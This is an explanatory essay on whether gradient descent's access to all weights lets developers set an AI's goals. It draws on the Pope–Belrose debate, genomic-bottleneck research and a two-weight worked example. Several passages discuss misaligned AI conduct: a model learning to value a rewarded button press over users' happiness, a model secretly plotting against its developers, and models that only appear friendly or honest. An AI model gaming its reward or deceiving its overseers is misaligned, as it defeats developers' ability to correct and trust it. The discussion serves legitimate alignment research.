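# Does access to every weight give gradient descent control over a model's goals?

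## What does it mean to say that gradient descent sets a model's goals directly?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or, more formally, parameters. Developers start with weights that are close to random, run the network on examples, and score its outputs with a loss, a number that falls as the outputs get closer to the desired ones. They usually lower the loss with gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates how much the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. It then shifts all the weights a little, in the combination that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats the process. The common version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch of data for each step.

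Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are usually trained in stages. First the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples or rewards. Some fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, which trains the model to increase a reward for what it did instead of reducing a loss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's judgments of the model's answers, usually through a second network trained to predict those judgments. After fine-tuning, the developer normally stops changing the weights and puts the model into use, where it may get requests that look nothing like the training data.

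Loss and reward measure only what happened in training, but the argument about AI goals is mostly about what happens later. A model's learned goal is whatever its behaviour tends to bring about, including in situations unlike its training, so a low loss does not by itself establish what that goal is.

Some researchers cite human evolution as a warning that a process can select strongly for one thing and still produce minds that pursue another. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, a criterion that biologists call inclusive genetic fitness because it also counts the copies that relatives pass on. But the people it produced want other things. They use contraception, and they eat ice cream even when the extra calories do nothing for anyone's descendants. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced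 AI, makes this argument. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares (2023) imagined someone who has bred squirrels to reproduce well and is reassured that they have not invented birth control. Squirrels are not clever enough to invent it, so the fact that they haven't is hardly any evidence about what cleverer squirrels would do.

### The claim that AI training is different

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, thinks the human case has a specific cause that does not apply to AI. Evolution could act on how people learn and on their reward circuitry, the parts of the brain that make some experiences feel good, but not on their values. Values form within a single lifetime, while selection works across generations, through a genome that holds far less information than the wiring of a brain. Our ancestors also had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so selection could not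 favour circuitry that made them want it. Pope compares the task to getting a plane to a chosen airport by adjusting only the shape of its body before takeoff.

Pope also disputes that modern people show what happens when a trained system meets new conditions. He regards a person born today as a new training run, with roughly the same learning machinery as our ancestors but very different data. Contraception would then show that two learners with different upbringings turn out differently, which is a much weaker lesson than the one usually drawn from it. Pope thinks SGD has neither of evolution's limitations, because it acts directly on the network's values and thinking, and a network trained on human writing will presumably have a concept of human values for training to work with.

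Pope and Nora Belrose, another machine-learning researcher, presented a version of this to a wider audience in late 2023 in the essay *AI is easy to control*. They estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% and wrote that for AIs "we are the innate reward system". Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, wrote that he was unsure what this meant even for language models, and that it made no sense to him for the more brain-like kind of AI he expects. Belrose replied under the post that "we are directly updating the AI's neural circuitry with white box optimizers". She expected this to hold for a very wide range of future systems, so long as developers align them by this kind of optimization rather than with incentives or carefully worded prompts.

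A commenter made the boldest version of this claim in reply to *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (So8res, 2023), an October post in which Soares had used the ice cream example. The commenter argued that evolution selects genomes, not the content of minds. Genomes are selected partly for their distant effects on what minds learn and do, and surroundings matter too, so there is a lot of "slack" between what selection favours and what a mind comes to want. SGD, the commenter said, has no such slack because it acts directly on associations, reflexes and decisions, so a developer who controls the training data can mould the model's circuits as desired. Another participant found this "much too strong", pointing out that in RLHF, for instance, people's judgments reach the network being trained through a learned model of those judgments.

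### Two readings of "white box"

Much of the dispute over the 2023 essay was about its use of "white box" for AIs and "black box" for human brains. Pope and Belrose explained the contrast in a passage that Byrnes quotes. If we could observe and modify everything in a human brain, they wrote, an algorithm could calculate exactly which changes to its synapses would produce a desired change in behaviour. Because we can't, parents and teachers rely on role models, rewards and punishments, which sometimes backfire.

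Soares took "white box" as a claim about understanding. He wrote that there is a huge gap between having a network's weights and knowing what is going on inside it. He found some hope in developers having the weights, but lost much of it because of the slow pace of interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internals compute. Pope replied in the comments that Soares had completely misunderstood the point, which had almost nothing to do with interpretability. Pope and Belrose meant that white-box optimization controls things better than black-box optimization, even when the person running the optimizer has no idea how the network works.

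Black-box and white-box optimizers find improvements differently, though neither requires anyone to understand the resulting network. A black-box optimizer uses only the loss. It changes some weights at random, keeps the change if the loss falls, and tries again. A white-box optimizer uses the network's internal structure to compute how each weight affects the loss, so it can improve all the weights at once without guessing.

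So Pope was right that Soares had answered a different claim. But the correction also limits what "white box" can deliver. If white-box optimization needs no understanding of the model, running it doesn't provide any. A developer can run it for months, watch the loss fall, and still be unable to tell from the weights what the model will pursue in a situation that training never covered. Soares's worry about unreadable weights therefore still applies to checking the model's goal, though it is no objection to using gradient descent to lower the loss.

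Byrnes, tired of the argument, proposed that everyone drop both terms and agree on two facts. The first is that if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, satisfactorily explaining why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades, whereas the designers of an airplane that pitches left in thin air could explain the fault fairly soon. The second is that anyone who trains a language model can look at any of its billions of weights and perform gradient descent on them, which no one can do even to a mouse's brain. He thought neither fact on its own should make a person optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

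### The argument in steps

The argument from evolution to developers' control over AI goals can be reconstructed in four steps, though this version is somewhat starker than anything Pope or Belrose wrote.

1. Human goals came apart from reproductive success because natural selection could write only a genome.
2. Gradient descent can write every weight in a network.
3. So the thing that made human goals come apart is missing from AI training.
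4. So developers can set an AI's goals.

Both sides of the debate agree that gradient descent can change every weight. Byrnes, who is far more pessimistic than Pope and Belrose, said that all sides should accept this. Sam Marks, another critic of their position, listed white-box access as an advantage that developers have with networks but not with people. He also agreed that the comparison to evolution is misleading in many respects. Even Soares counted access to the weights as a reason for hope.

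People disagree about what follows from this. If the narrowness of the genome fully explains why people use contraception, then networks lack that cause of failure, but they may have others. One of Pope's readers suggested a possible cause, which is that a network has no separate module for values that gradient descent could edit. As with natural selection, each update depends only on which small changes improve the score, not on how they improve it.

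Pope's conclusion from the evolutionary comparison is often more modest than step 4. He told Soares that evolution and machine learning have different causal structures, so we can't validly infer what will happen in machine learning from what happened in evolution. If he is right, a warning based on evolution loses its support, and whether developers can set a model's goals remains an open question. Showing that they can would require evidence from AI training itself.

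One of Pope and Belrose's positive arguments is that human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so as models grow more capable, an aligned one will arrive before one that could destroy civilization. Soares had objected that a model might know what people want and not care. Pope replied that the essay's point was about what networks readily come to act on, and in what order. Pope and Belrose also argued, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, that gradient descent would make a model less likely to secretly plan to kill its developers, because the circuitry behind the plot could improve performance more if it were used for something else. Byrnes countered that a person can have a secret desire for years, through millions of thoughts, without the brain overwriting it. He guessed that brains adjust desires by a cruder learning rule than gradient descent. Belrose asked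 why anyone should expect the brain's reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and how we know that it doesn't.

These arguments depend on how training behaves much more than on how many weights it can change.

### Reach, credit assignment and control

The word "direct" makes the last step look shorter than it is, because it runs together three different properties of a training procedure.

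An optimizer's reach is the set of weights it can change. Even a program that adds random noise to all the weights and keeps the changes that lower the loss has the same reach as gradient descent, but it would be a hopeless way to train a large language model. So reach can't be what makes gradient descent powerful, though it is usually the property people have in mind when they contrast the genome with the network.

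Credit assignment means working out how much each weight contributed to the loss, in order to change the weights in ways that reduce it. Gradient descent computes an accurate figure for each weight, for small changes and on the current batch of data. Natural selection has much less information, because an animal's entire life yields only one count of surviving descendants for the whole genome. Pope had this advantage of gradient descent in mind when he corrected Soares, and whatever force the argument about secret plots has comes from it. Marks conceded part of that argument too, since he thought that gradient-based training probably makes it harder for a model to retain thinking that does not directly help it score well.

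But gradient descent assigns credit for lowering the loss, and the developer's intentions don't enter the calculation. If circuitry that serves an unintended goal also produces outputs that score well in training, accurate credit assignment will strengthen it.

Control over a goal is the developer's ability to choose the goal a model learns. A developer can test for it by changing the intended goal and seeing whether what the model pursues outside training changes to match. The developer can express the new intention through the data and the loss or reward, but everything else, such as the network's design, its starting weights and the amount of training, must stay the same.

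In easy cases, developers can choose what a model learns to do. For example, they can swap German training examples for French ones, and the model will answer new questions in French. Marks gives a harder example. Suppose a model knows that its human overseers have a thumbs-up button, and that during fine-tuning the button was pressed exactly when the human was happy. Marks thought it was not obvious whether the model would come to value happy humans or a pressed button.

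Suppose one developer wants happy users and another wants users to press a button. Both reward the model whenever a user presses the button, and in training users press it exactly when they are happy. If both developers start from the same weights and use the same data in the same order, with the same random choices, they end up with identical models. In both runs, gradient descent could change every weight, and its credit assignment could have been flawless. Yet in a situation where pressing the button would make the user miserable, the model cannot do what both developers wanted. Neither developer controlled what the model does in that situation, though one may get the behavior they wanted by luck.

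The example shows that access to every weight is not sufficient for control. It does not show that such cases are common, or that a careful developer couldn't break the tie by adding training examples in which the user is happy but the button isn't pressed, or the reverse. Access to every weight is not necessary for control either. Dog breeders choose which animals mate and don't adjust synapses directly, yet a breeder who wants a herding dog ends up with a different animal from one who wants a retriever.

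Belrose and Pope doubt that models have inner goals apart from their behaviour. The test does not require such goals, because it compares only what models tend to bring about. Soares also uses "caring about outcomes" to describe how AIs behave, without claiming anything about what goes on inside them. Both sides can therefore accept the test and still expect very different results from it.

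## What was evolution's bottleneck, and is a learner better off without one?

Pope's explanation of why people use contraception depends on how little information a genome can hold. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. Each base is one of four kinds and so carries at most 2 bits, which limits the whole genome to about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), put the limit at about a gigabyte, roughly the data in an hour of streaming video.

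The brain that the genome helps to build contains far more detail than the genome can hold. Zador counted about 10¹¹ neurons, each with more than 1,000 connections, or some 10¹⁴ connections (synapses) in all. Marking each synapse as strong or weak would take one bit per synapse, or 12.5 terabytes, over 16,000 times the genome's capacity. A complete wiring list would need more, because it has to identify the neuron that each synapse leads to, and picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Zador therefore put the full list at 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits and concluded that the genome is too small by at least six orders of magnitude. (At 2 bits per base the ratio is nearer 600,000.) He called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

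Gradient descent stores its results in the weights themselves, so a neural network has no separate, smaller genome. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and training can adjust all of them. At 16 bits per weight, they take up about 810 gigabytes, more than 1,000 times the capacity of the human genome.

These figures compare storage capacity, which is only an upper limit on the information a genome holds. Much of the human genome is repetitive, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) describes it as neither a blueprint nor an algorithm, so the 750 megabytes shouldn't be read as a plan for a person. The limit also varies between species, and the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as large as ours. Our genome could have been much bigger, and Zador took this as a hint that its small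 size may be useful, since a small genome has to rely on general wiring rules. But even a lungfish-sized genome, at around 30 gigabytes, would hold only about one bit for every 400 synapses in a human brain.

Evolution worked through the genome, which limited it in three ways. The genome holds little information, it affects values only through development and years of learning, and it can't refer to concepts that a brain hasn't formed yet. Gradient descent escapes some of these limits more completely than others.

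### Limited capacity

Some genomes are large enough to specify every connection in a brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. A table with a yes-or-no entry for every possible pair of its neurons would take about 91,000 bits, and its genome could hold about 2,000 such tables. A mammal's genome is too small to hold even one such table for its own brain.

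Natural selection also fills the genome slowly. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that selection among our ancestors could add only a handful of bits per generation. They think gradient descent can extract much more information from a thousand batches of text than selection encodes into genes over a thousand generations.

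Gradient descent doesn't have this handicap, and some critics of the evolution argument think the difference weakens it. There are at most 2^(6 billion) genomes of human length, but even at one bit per synapse there are 2^(100 trillion) ways to set a brain's synapses. So in any given environment, almost none of the possible brains has a genome that would produce it. Some of the brains without one may care about an abstract goal, such as inclusive genetic fitness, and would keep caring about it in any surroundings. If no genome of feasible size could reliably produce such a brain, evolution's failure to produce one is very weak evidence that training would fail too. It would be better evidence about a developer who could choose a network's architecture and a few training settings but couldn't train the weights toward anything in particular, and nobody tries to give an AI its goals that way.

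Extra capacity doesn't help choose among goals, though, because it makes room for weights that would serve many unwanted goals as well as for those that would serve suitable ones.

### Development and learning in between

Zador noted that learning can act on synapses directly, whereas evolution acts on them only through the genome. The genome encodes rules for wiring rather than behaviour itself, and a short rule can cover an enormous number of neurons. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), from Zador's laboratory, likewise infers from the sizes of the genome and the brain's wiring that brain development must follow orderly rules instead of a look-up table.

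The learning that follows development can change even traits that look built in. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length appear unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A commenter under Alex Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) quoted a review of a 1960s experiment in which Segall and colleagues measured the illusion in 16 societies. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari didn't see the illusion. The researchers suspected that growing up among the square corners of modern buildings trains the visual system to produce it. If surroundings can change how people judge length, a gene is unlikely to fix something as intricate as what an adult cares about.

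A change to the genome alters development, which alters the brain that does the learning, which alters the values the person ends up with. Each step depends on things outside the genome. Gradient descent skips the early part of this chain because it needs no developmental process to turn a compact code into a network.

Researchers have compared training a network to different biological processes. Pope compares it to a single lifetime. Zador thought that training has to do the work of both evolution, a slow outer loop, and learning, a fast inner loop, and he suggested that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning". On either view, developers can pass on more than animals can, because they can copy all of a trained network's weights and start the next stage of training from them, as they do when they fine-tune a language model, while an animal's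 offspring inherit the genome and have to grow and train a new brain.

Changing weights still doesn't set a model's goals directly, however, because what the model tends to bring about comes from billions of weights acting together. It is a much more direct way to shape a model's values than changing genes is to shape a person's, but the developer doesn't see every step between the weights and the values. More of those steps would be hidden if the system kept learning after its developers had finished training it.

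### Concepts that don't exist yet

Turner, an alignment researcher, began with the example of a developer who wants an AI to value trees and expects it to learn a fairly human-like concept of a tree. Before training, nobody knows which circuits will represent trees or how, so the developer can't write a program in advance that reads the network's internals and counts how many trees the AI believes there are.

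Turner argued that a genome, too, can't locate the concepts that a brain learns. A person learns the concept of death, and it probably doesn't form at a predictable place among the neurons, so the genome can't contain instructions for a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. He inferred the same about thoughts of one's family, of cheating on a partner or of someone's higher status. Genes help produce all these concepts, as a training program helps produce a network's concepts, but helping to produce a concept doesn't make it possible to locate it. A genome can attach responses to the senses, because the nerves from the eye are in predictable places. For example, it could wire a simple detector for cute faces to the retina and have it trigger a reward.

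Turner rejected the idea that concepts form in regular places, with the concept of a person always at about the same distance from the brain areas that detect edges and shapes. People blind from birth develop very different functional areas, so a circuit connected to the usual place for "person" would miss the concept in their brains. If such a circuit were what makes people care about one another, people blind from birth would lack that concern. He put the chance that evolution had found some other way to detect thoughts about people at under 4%. After talking with the researcher Richard Ngo, he raised his estimate for access to several kinds of mental event to 8%, and he later lowered it to 3%.

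Readers thought this far too confident. One proposed that genomes solve the problem by "proxy matching". A newly hatched chick has a crude inborn circuit that responds to large things moving nearby, which in a normal upbringing are almost always its parents. The circuit's signal lets the chick learn to attach to them, and the learned circuit then takes over. The evidence for this mechanism is that chicks will follow a human or a glider instead if they meet one at the critical time. Another reader suggested that a genome could in effect carry a few compressed sample images of trees and connect a response to whichever neuron reacts to them most strongly.

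Another critic argued that organisms without brains already seek food and avoid danger, so the genome had working control systems for the body long before large brains evolved. The newer parts of the brain learn to predict signals from inside the body, among other things, which ties many of their concepts to those older systems from the start. For example, thinking of a menacing stranger with a weapon can set off the body's fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked how anyone knew that it gave the genome access to abstract concepts. He also replied that imprinting works on things the animal can see, and that he had never said the genome couldn't access those.

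Everyone in this debate accepts that genes can act through signals available early to influence what people come to value. They disagree about whether that counts as locating a concept and how often it works.

Gradient descent has this handicap too, at least at the start. A loss function is computed from a model's outputs and the training data, and nothing in it picks out the model's future concept of a tree or of a happy user. A rewarded button press is like the chick's moving object, in that it's easy to detect and usually accompanies what the developer cares about. Gradient descent does have a great advantage over selection, because it can continue after the concepts have formed and can start from a network that already has them, whereas every human brain has to form them again. But the loss still doesn't specify which of those concepts the model should act on.

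Turner thought it would be enormous news for AI alignment if genes really can't address most such concepts. A commenter agreed, because they expected that the genome has indirect ways of guiding people toward values that were adaptive for their ancestors, and that developers will be able to guide an AI's values by similar methods.

### How much a genome does specify

Despite the three handicaps, genomes determine a good deal of animal behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by a foster mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Rats avoid the smell of fox urine without learning to, and spiders hunt from birth. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) give two more examples in *Complex computation from developmental priors*: newly hatched turtles head for the sea, and mice respond to a looming shape.

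Zador thought such behaviour was the main reason animals cope so soon after birth. A squirrel can jump between trees within months, which leaves little time for learning from scratch. Other things being equal, a species that starts life at 98% of its adult ability will outcompete one that starts at 50%. He also thought that inborn structure and learning work together. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces at first sight, but they have to learn which face belongs to whom.

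But the genome can produce a trait called "innate" quite indirectly. Turner cited an old dispute about why chicks peck, in which Konrad Lorenz called pecking innate and the psychologist Daniel Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. According to another of Turner's readers, psychologists used to think the fear of snakes and spiders was itself hardwired, but more recent work suggests that the visual system prioritizes snake-like shapes, which makes people more likely to learn to fear them. In both cases the genome has a large and fairly reliable effect through a small influence at the right stage.

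A commenter under *The heritability of human values*, a behaviour-genetics critique of Turner and Pope, guessed that it would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe our inborn reward circuitry, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult likes and wants.

That estimate is loose, but it fits the animal evidence. A genome can specify a burrow or an aversion, but it leaves most of an adult's particular desires to experience. So although evolution could write only a genome, it still had considerable influence over goals that simple signals can anchor. It had much less influence over abstract goals, and inclusive genetic fitness is about as abstract as a goal can be. Pope's explanation of contraception is consistent with this, but the wider claim that selection never influenced values is not, unless one defines values to exclude a rat's dislike of foxes.

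### The case for a narrow channel

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly while natural selection works through a small genome. They use this difference to argue that AI training is *less* likely to produce the values we want.

They argue that, among our ancestors, people who looked like good friends did better than people who didn't. Someone could look like a good friend by carrying a complete guide to when betrayal is safe and behaving well the rest of the time, but no genome has room for such a guide. Genes that make someone a real friend are, in their words, "a simple hack" for achieving the same appearance. They explain honesty similarly, and add that our ancestors had to look honest in many situations before they were clever enough to work out when lying would go unpunished.

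Gradient descent isn't under this constraint, because it can store a huge number of conversational patterns, each suited to different circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that it has some bias toward simple solutions, but they think natural selection's is much stronger. A model could therefore say the right thing about friendship in every kind of conversation it was trained on without having the general disposition that would make it behave well in a new kind. They conclude that gradient descent should not be expected to give an AI human values, even if developers trained it in a copy of the hunter-gatherer world.

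Yudkowsky and Soares connect this to a picture of the language models of 2024. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with about four operations that must happen in sequence, so it can take at most about 500 serial steps before it produces its next piece of text. Their "wild guess" was that the model consists mostly of a vast number of fairly shallow memorised patterns that overlap and work together. They wrote this in 2025 and already found that year's models less shallow. The argument about honesty depends only on the claim that a wide channel has room for exceptions that don't fit through a narrow one, so it holds even if the guess is wrong.

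Other mammals are a problem for this explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares say themselves that most evolved creatures are nothing like humans in this respect, and that lions routinely kill other lions' cubs. According to Zador, the human genome is about average in size for a mammal. Lions presumably have much the same bottleneck as we do, yet selection favoured infanticide in them. A small genome may push selection toward simple solutions, but an animal's way of life determines which simple solutions help it reproduce. Friendliness needed a species whose members depended on one another's trust, and also the bottleneck, if it mattered at all.

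The other half of the argument is also open to question. A network with room for a million special cases might still learn a general rule, because the rule is easier for training to reach. Human honesty has exceptions too, and people work out many of them for themselves over their lives. Yudkowsky and Soares have given a reason to doubt that a wider channel is always an improvement. But whether it produces shallower friendliness depends on what training finds, which storage capacity alone doesn't determine.

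Some neuroscientists are more hopeful about borrowing from evolution. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap that Zador co-wrote, suggests trying to work out the brain's loss and reward functions, and building safeguards into AI by retracing the stages of natural evolution. It proposes copying selected features, such as the capacity for cooperation, because a faithful copy of a human mind would include its faults. Yudkowsky and Soares think any such attempt would probably leave out at least one cause that biologists haven't discovered. The roadmap describes many of its proposals as embryonic, so no result can settle the disagreement yet.

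### Networks trained through an artificial bottleneck

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested an artificial bottleneck using two networks. The larger p-network (for phenotype) does the task, and the smaller g-network (for genome) generates its weights. Every neuron in the p-network has a label of ones and zeros, a little like the chemical tags that guide growing nerve fibres. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. Because it has far fewer weights than it must generate, it can't store each one separately and has to capture patterns in them instead.

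The researchers trained the p-network briefly on its task, trained the g-network to imitate the resulting weights, then used the g-network's imperfect imitation as the p-network's new starting point. For handwritten digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times. Finally, they tested how well a p-network performed with weights produced by the g-network, without further training. On the two image tasks below, a network with random weights gets about 10% right.

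| Task | Compression | Correct before further learning | Correct after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of thing (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the video game BeamRider, a network with generated weights played nearly as well as a trained one from the first episodes, even at about 3,500-fold compression. When the researchers shuffled the digit network's generated weights, its score fell to chance, so the g-network had captured specific wiring, not just a good overall spread of values.

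On the photographs, the compressed networks started higher on the learning curve than networks with random weights, but they then followed the same curve rather than learning faster. Compression also didn't always extract something general. A g-network trained on digits gave no help with pictures of clothing, and the p-network learned those slightly more slowly than one with random weights, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. In the move from photographs to house numbers, however, the compressed version helped as much as copying all the weights did, with 92 times fewer numbers to pass on.

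These results support Zador's view that a small genome can carry a lot of skill, but they are a limited model of evolution. Gradient descent trained both networks, and Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that feeding learned weights back into the "genome" is Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic. The compression is also well below the human figure of at least 16,000-fold.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) compares a network trained through a bottleneck with one trained directly. The networks read a stream of ones and zeros and had to remember recent digits. In one task, they had to determine whether the latest digit matched an earlier one. In the other, they had to determine whether the last several digits included an odd or even number of ones (their parity). The researchers trained a module of 20 to 80 neurons on the easiest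 version of a task. Once it passed 98% accuracy, they froze its internal wiring, attached a copy, and trained the copy on the next harder version. They continued until the networks could handle spans of up to 40 digits.

In direct training, gradient descent adjusted every connection between one module and the next, and an 80-neuron module needs 6,400 of them for each link. In indirect training, it adjusted only a small g-network, with three layers of 16 neurons, that generated all the links. Both methods solved equally hard tasks, but the number of weights to train grew with every added module under direct training and stayed almost constant with the g-network. These networks have no score from before learning because their output connections were learning throughout.

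Direct training and the g-network produced very different wiring. Under direct training, the links between different modules had almost nothing in common, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.14, while the g-network produced very similar links, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.90. Hamidi and colleagues could reconstruct the g-network's links to 90% accuracy from 2 to 6 basic patterns, but needed about 25 for the directly trained ones. When they added random noise to the links, networks with small modules tolerated it better if a g-network had generated their links. The bottleneck also had a drawback. Some g-networks were slow to get started, depending on their random initial weights, which was rarely a problem with direct training.

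So two networks can do the same job equally well with very different wiring, and a narrow channel favours the more regular wiring. This supports the premise that Yudkowsky and Soares need. But in both studies the researchers chose each network's task and scored how well it performed, so they measured skills rather than goals.

The experiment by Shuvaev and colleagues most relevant to dispositions used a simulated cheetah rewarded for forward speed. Networks that started from random weights often found odd ways to earn the reward, such as tumbling on their heads or sliding on their backs. Networks that started from a g-network, with 4.9-fold compression, learned only ordinary running. When the researchers raised gravity by half, the compressed network did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts. The uncompressed network took much longer because its odd methods no longer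 worked and it had to unlearn them.

Here a bottleneck did discourage a solution that scores well in training and fails elsewhere, though the evidence comes from a handful of training runs with very mild compression. The difference was in how the cheetah moved, since every version had the same goal of moving forward. The simpler solution also may not be the one the developer intended. For the model that learns from a thumbs-up button, "get the button pressed" could well be a simpler rule than "make the user happy", and a bottleneck might then favour the wrong goal more strongly. To find out, researchers would have to train networks with and without a bottleneck on a task where two goals earn the same reward, then test them where the goals conflict.

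## How does a developer's intention reach the weights?

Suppose a developer wants a model to make its users happy. The developer can't enter that goal into the training program directly, so they have to express it as examples or as a rule for scoring outputs. Gradient descent then uses these to change the weights. The formula for a single change shows how much of the developer's intention can reach the weights.

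### The update

Training repeats one short calculation:

new weights = old weights − h × ∇L(old weights)

L is the loss, which depends on all the weights. Its gradient, ∇L, lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. If the slope for a weight is 2, raising that weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002. Subtracting the gradient moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and weights with steeper slopes move further. The developer picks h, a small positive number called the step size or learning rate.

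The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains why this works. When all the weights change slightly, the loss changes by roughly the sum, over the weights, of each change times its slope. The update makes each change −h times the slope, where h is the step size, so the loss changes by roughly −h times the sum of the squared slopes, which is a decrease unless every slope is zero. The approximation leaves out terms that grow with h², so it holds only for small steps. Too large a step can overshoot the minimum, and too small a step makes training slow.

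To see where the developer's wish comes in, take a common loss, the squared difference between the network's output and a target. Write f(x, w) for the output on input x with weights w, and y for the target. The loss on one example is (f(x, w) − y)², and the chain rule of calculus gives its gradient:

∇L = 2 × (f(x, w) − y) × ∇f(x, w)

The part in brackets is the error. ∇f is the sensitivity, or how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. With many examples, the program averages the product of the two over them. The sensitivity depends on the network's design, its current weights and the input, but not on the target. So a developer who wants something different can express that in this formula only by changing the inputs, the targets or the rule that compares outputs with targets.

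In a network with many layers, the chain rule has a factor for each layer. The backpropagation algorithm handles these factors efficiently. It runs the example forward through the network and stores each neuron's activity. Then it calculates how the loss depends on the final output and passes that error signal back one layer at a time. The slope for a weight is the activity of the neuron it leads from multiplied by the error signal at the neuron it leads to. This is the "white box" part of the optimization, but the target enters only once, at the last layer.

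Developers also choose the architecture, the starting weights, the step size and the order of the data. Some add a penalty for large weights to the loss. All of these can affect what a model learns, but nobody knows how to choose a step size that gives a model the goal of making users happy. In ordinary training, a developer who wants the model to have a different goal changes the examples and the scores.

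### Two intentions, one model

Two developers who want different things can end up with the same model, as the example of happy users and pressed buttons showed. Gradient descent computes each update from the current weights, the examples and the scoring rule. Two intentions that lead to the same examples and scoring rule therefore produce the same model, provided both runs start from the same weights and use the same random seed, the number that fixes every random choice in a training run.

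At the first step, both programs calculate the gradient from the same weights, examples and scores. They therefore make the same update and begin the second step with equal weights. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two finished models have identical weights.

This proof assumes nothing about the network's size or the quality of the optimizer. It holds for Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that scales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients, because the two developers' past gradients are the same too. It also holds for an optimizer that makes random changes and keeps the good ones, as long as both developers use the same random seed.

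Different seeds would usually produce different models, but the seeds would cause that difference, not the developers' intentions. If the developers swapped seeds, each would get the other's model. Over many seeds, both would get the same mixture of models.

In reinforcement learning, the two scoring rules only need to give the same score to each output the model produces in training. In supervised learning, where the training program compares outputs with targets, the rules must also have the same slope at those outputs. Their scores can differ by any amount for outputs that never occur in training.

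Sam Marks's comment under Byrnes's post uses the example of a thumbs-up button. If someone presses the button in exactly those training episodes where the human is happy, a developer who rewards happiness and one who rewards button presses give the same rewards, so every update is the same. Inductive bias then determines what the model pursues when happiness and button presses no longer match. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure favour one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

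Marks thought that "humans are happy" and "the button is pressed" are about equally simple to a model that knows enough about the world. He didn't find the comparison with people reassuring either, because lots of people get addicted to things, which he likened to forming a drive to act directly on one's own reward circuitry. He also pointed out that a model can't come to value the button until it knows the button exists, so this kind of failure might appear suddenly as models get larger and learn more.

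### A model with two weights

A model with only two weights shows how much the data can leave open. Its output is

w1·x1 + w2·x2

Let x1 stand for the user's happiness, x2 for the button, and the output for how highly the model rates a situation. In training, x1 and x2 always have the same value, x, which is also the target output.

The output on a training example is (w1 + w2)x, and the error is (w1 + w2 − 1)x. The output's sensitivity to w1 is x1 and to w2 is x2, and both equal x. The loss therefore has the same slope in both weights, 2(w1 + w2 − 1)x², and every update moves them by the same amount. Their sum approaches 1, where the loss is zero, and their difference never changes.

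For example, start at (0, 0) with x = 1 and a step size of 0.1. The error is −1, both slopes are −2, and the first update moves the weights to (0.2, 0.2). The error is now −0.6, and the next update moves them to (0.32, 0.32). Each step removes 40% of the remaining error, and the weights settle at (0.5, 0.5). Other starting points lead elsewhere:

| Starting weights (w1, w2) | Final weights | Final training loss | Output for a happy user who doesn't press the button (x1 = 1, x2 = 0) |
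|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1.5 |
| (3, −2) | (3, −2) | 0 | 3 |

The weights (3, −2) never move because they already add up to 1, so the loss is zero from the start. All three models fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent could change every weight, and it calculated every slope exactly.

A developer who cares only about happiness wants the weights (1, 0), and one who cares only about the button wants (0, 1). Both pairs give zero loss. But training ends at (1, 0) only if w1 starts exactly 1 greater than w2, because no amount of data with x1 = x2 can change the difference between the weights.

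One extra training example fixes this. If the case x1 = 1, x2 = 0 is added with a target of 1, then w1 must be 1, and since the weights must still add up to 1, w2 must be 0. With a small enough step size, gradient descent reaches (1, 0) from any starting weights. The developer who prefers the button can give the same case a target of 0, and training will reach (0, 1) instead. So both developers now control what the model does. The extra case is a distinguishing example, a training case in which two candidate goals require different behaviour.

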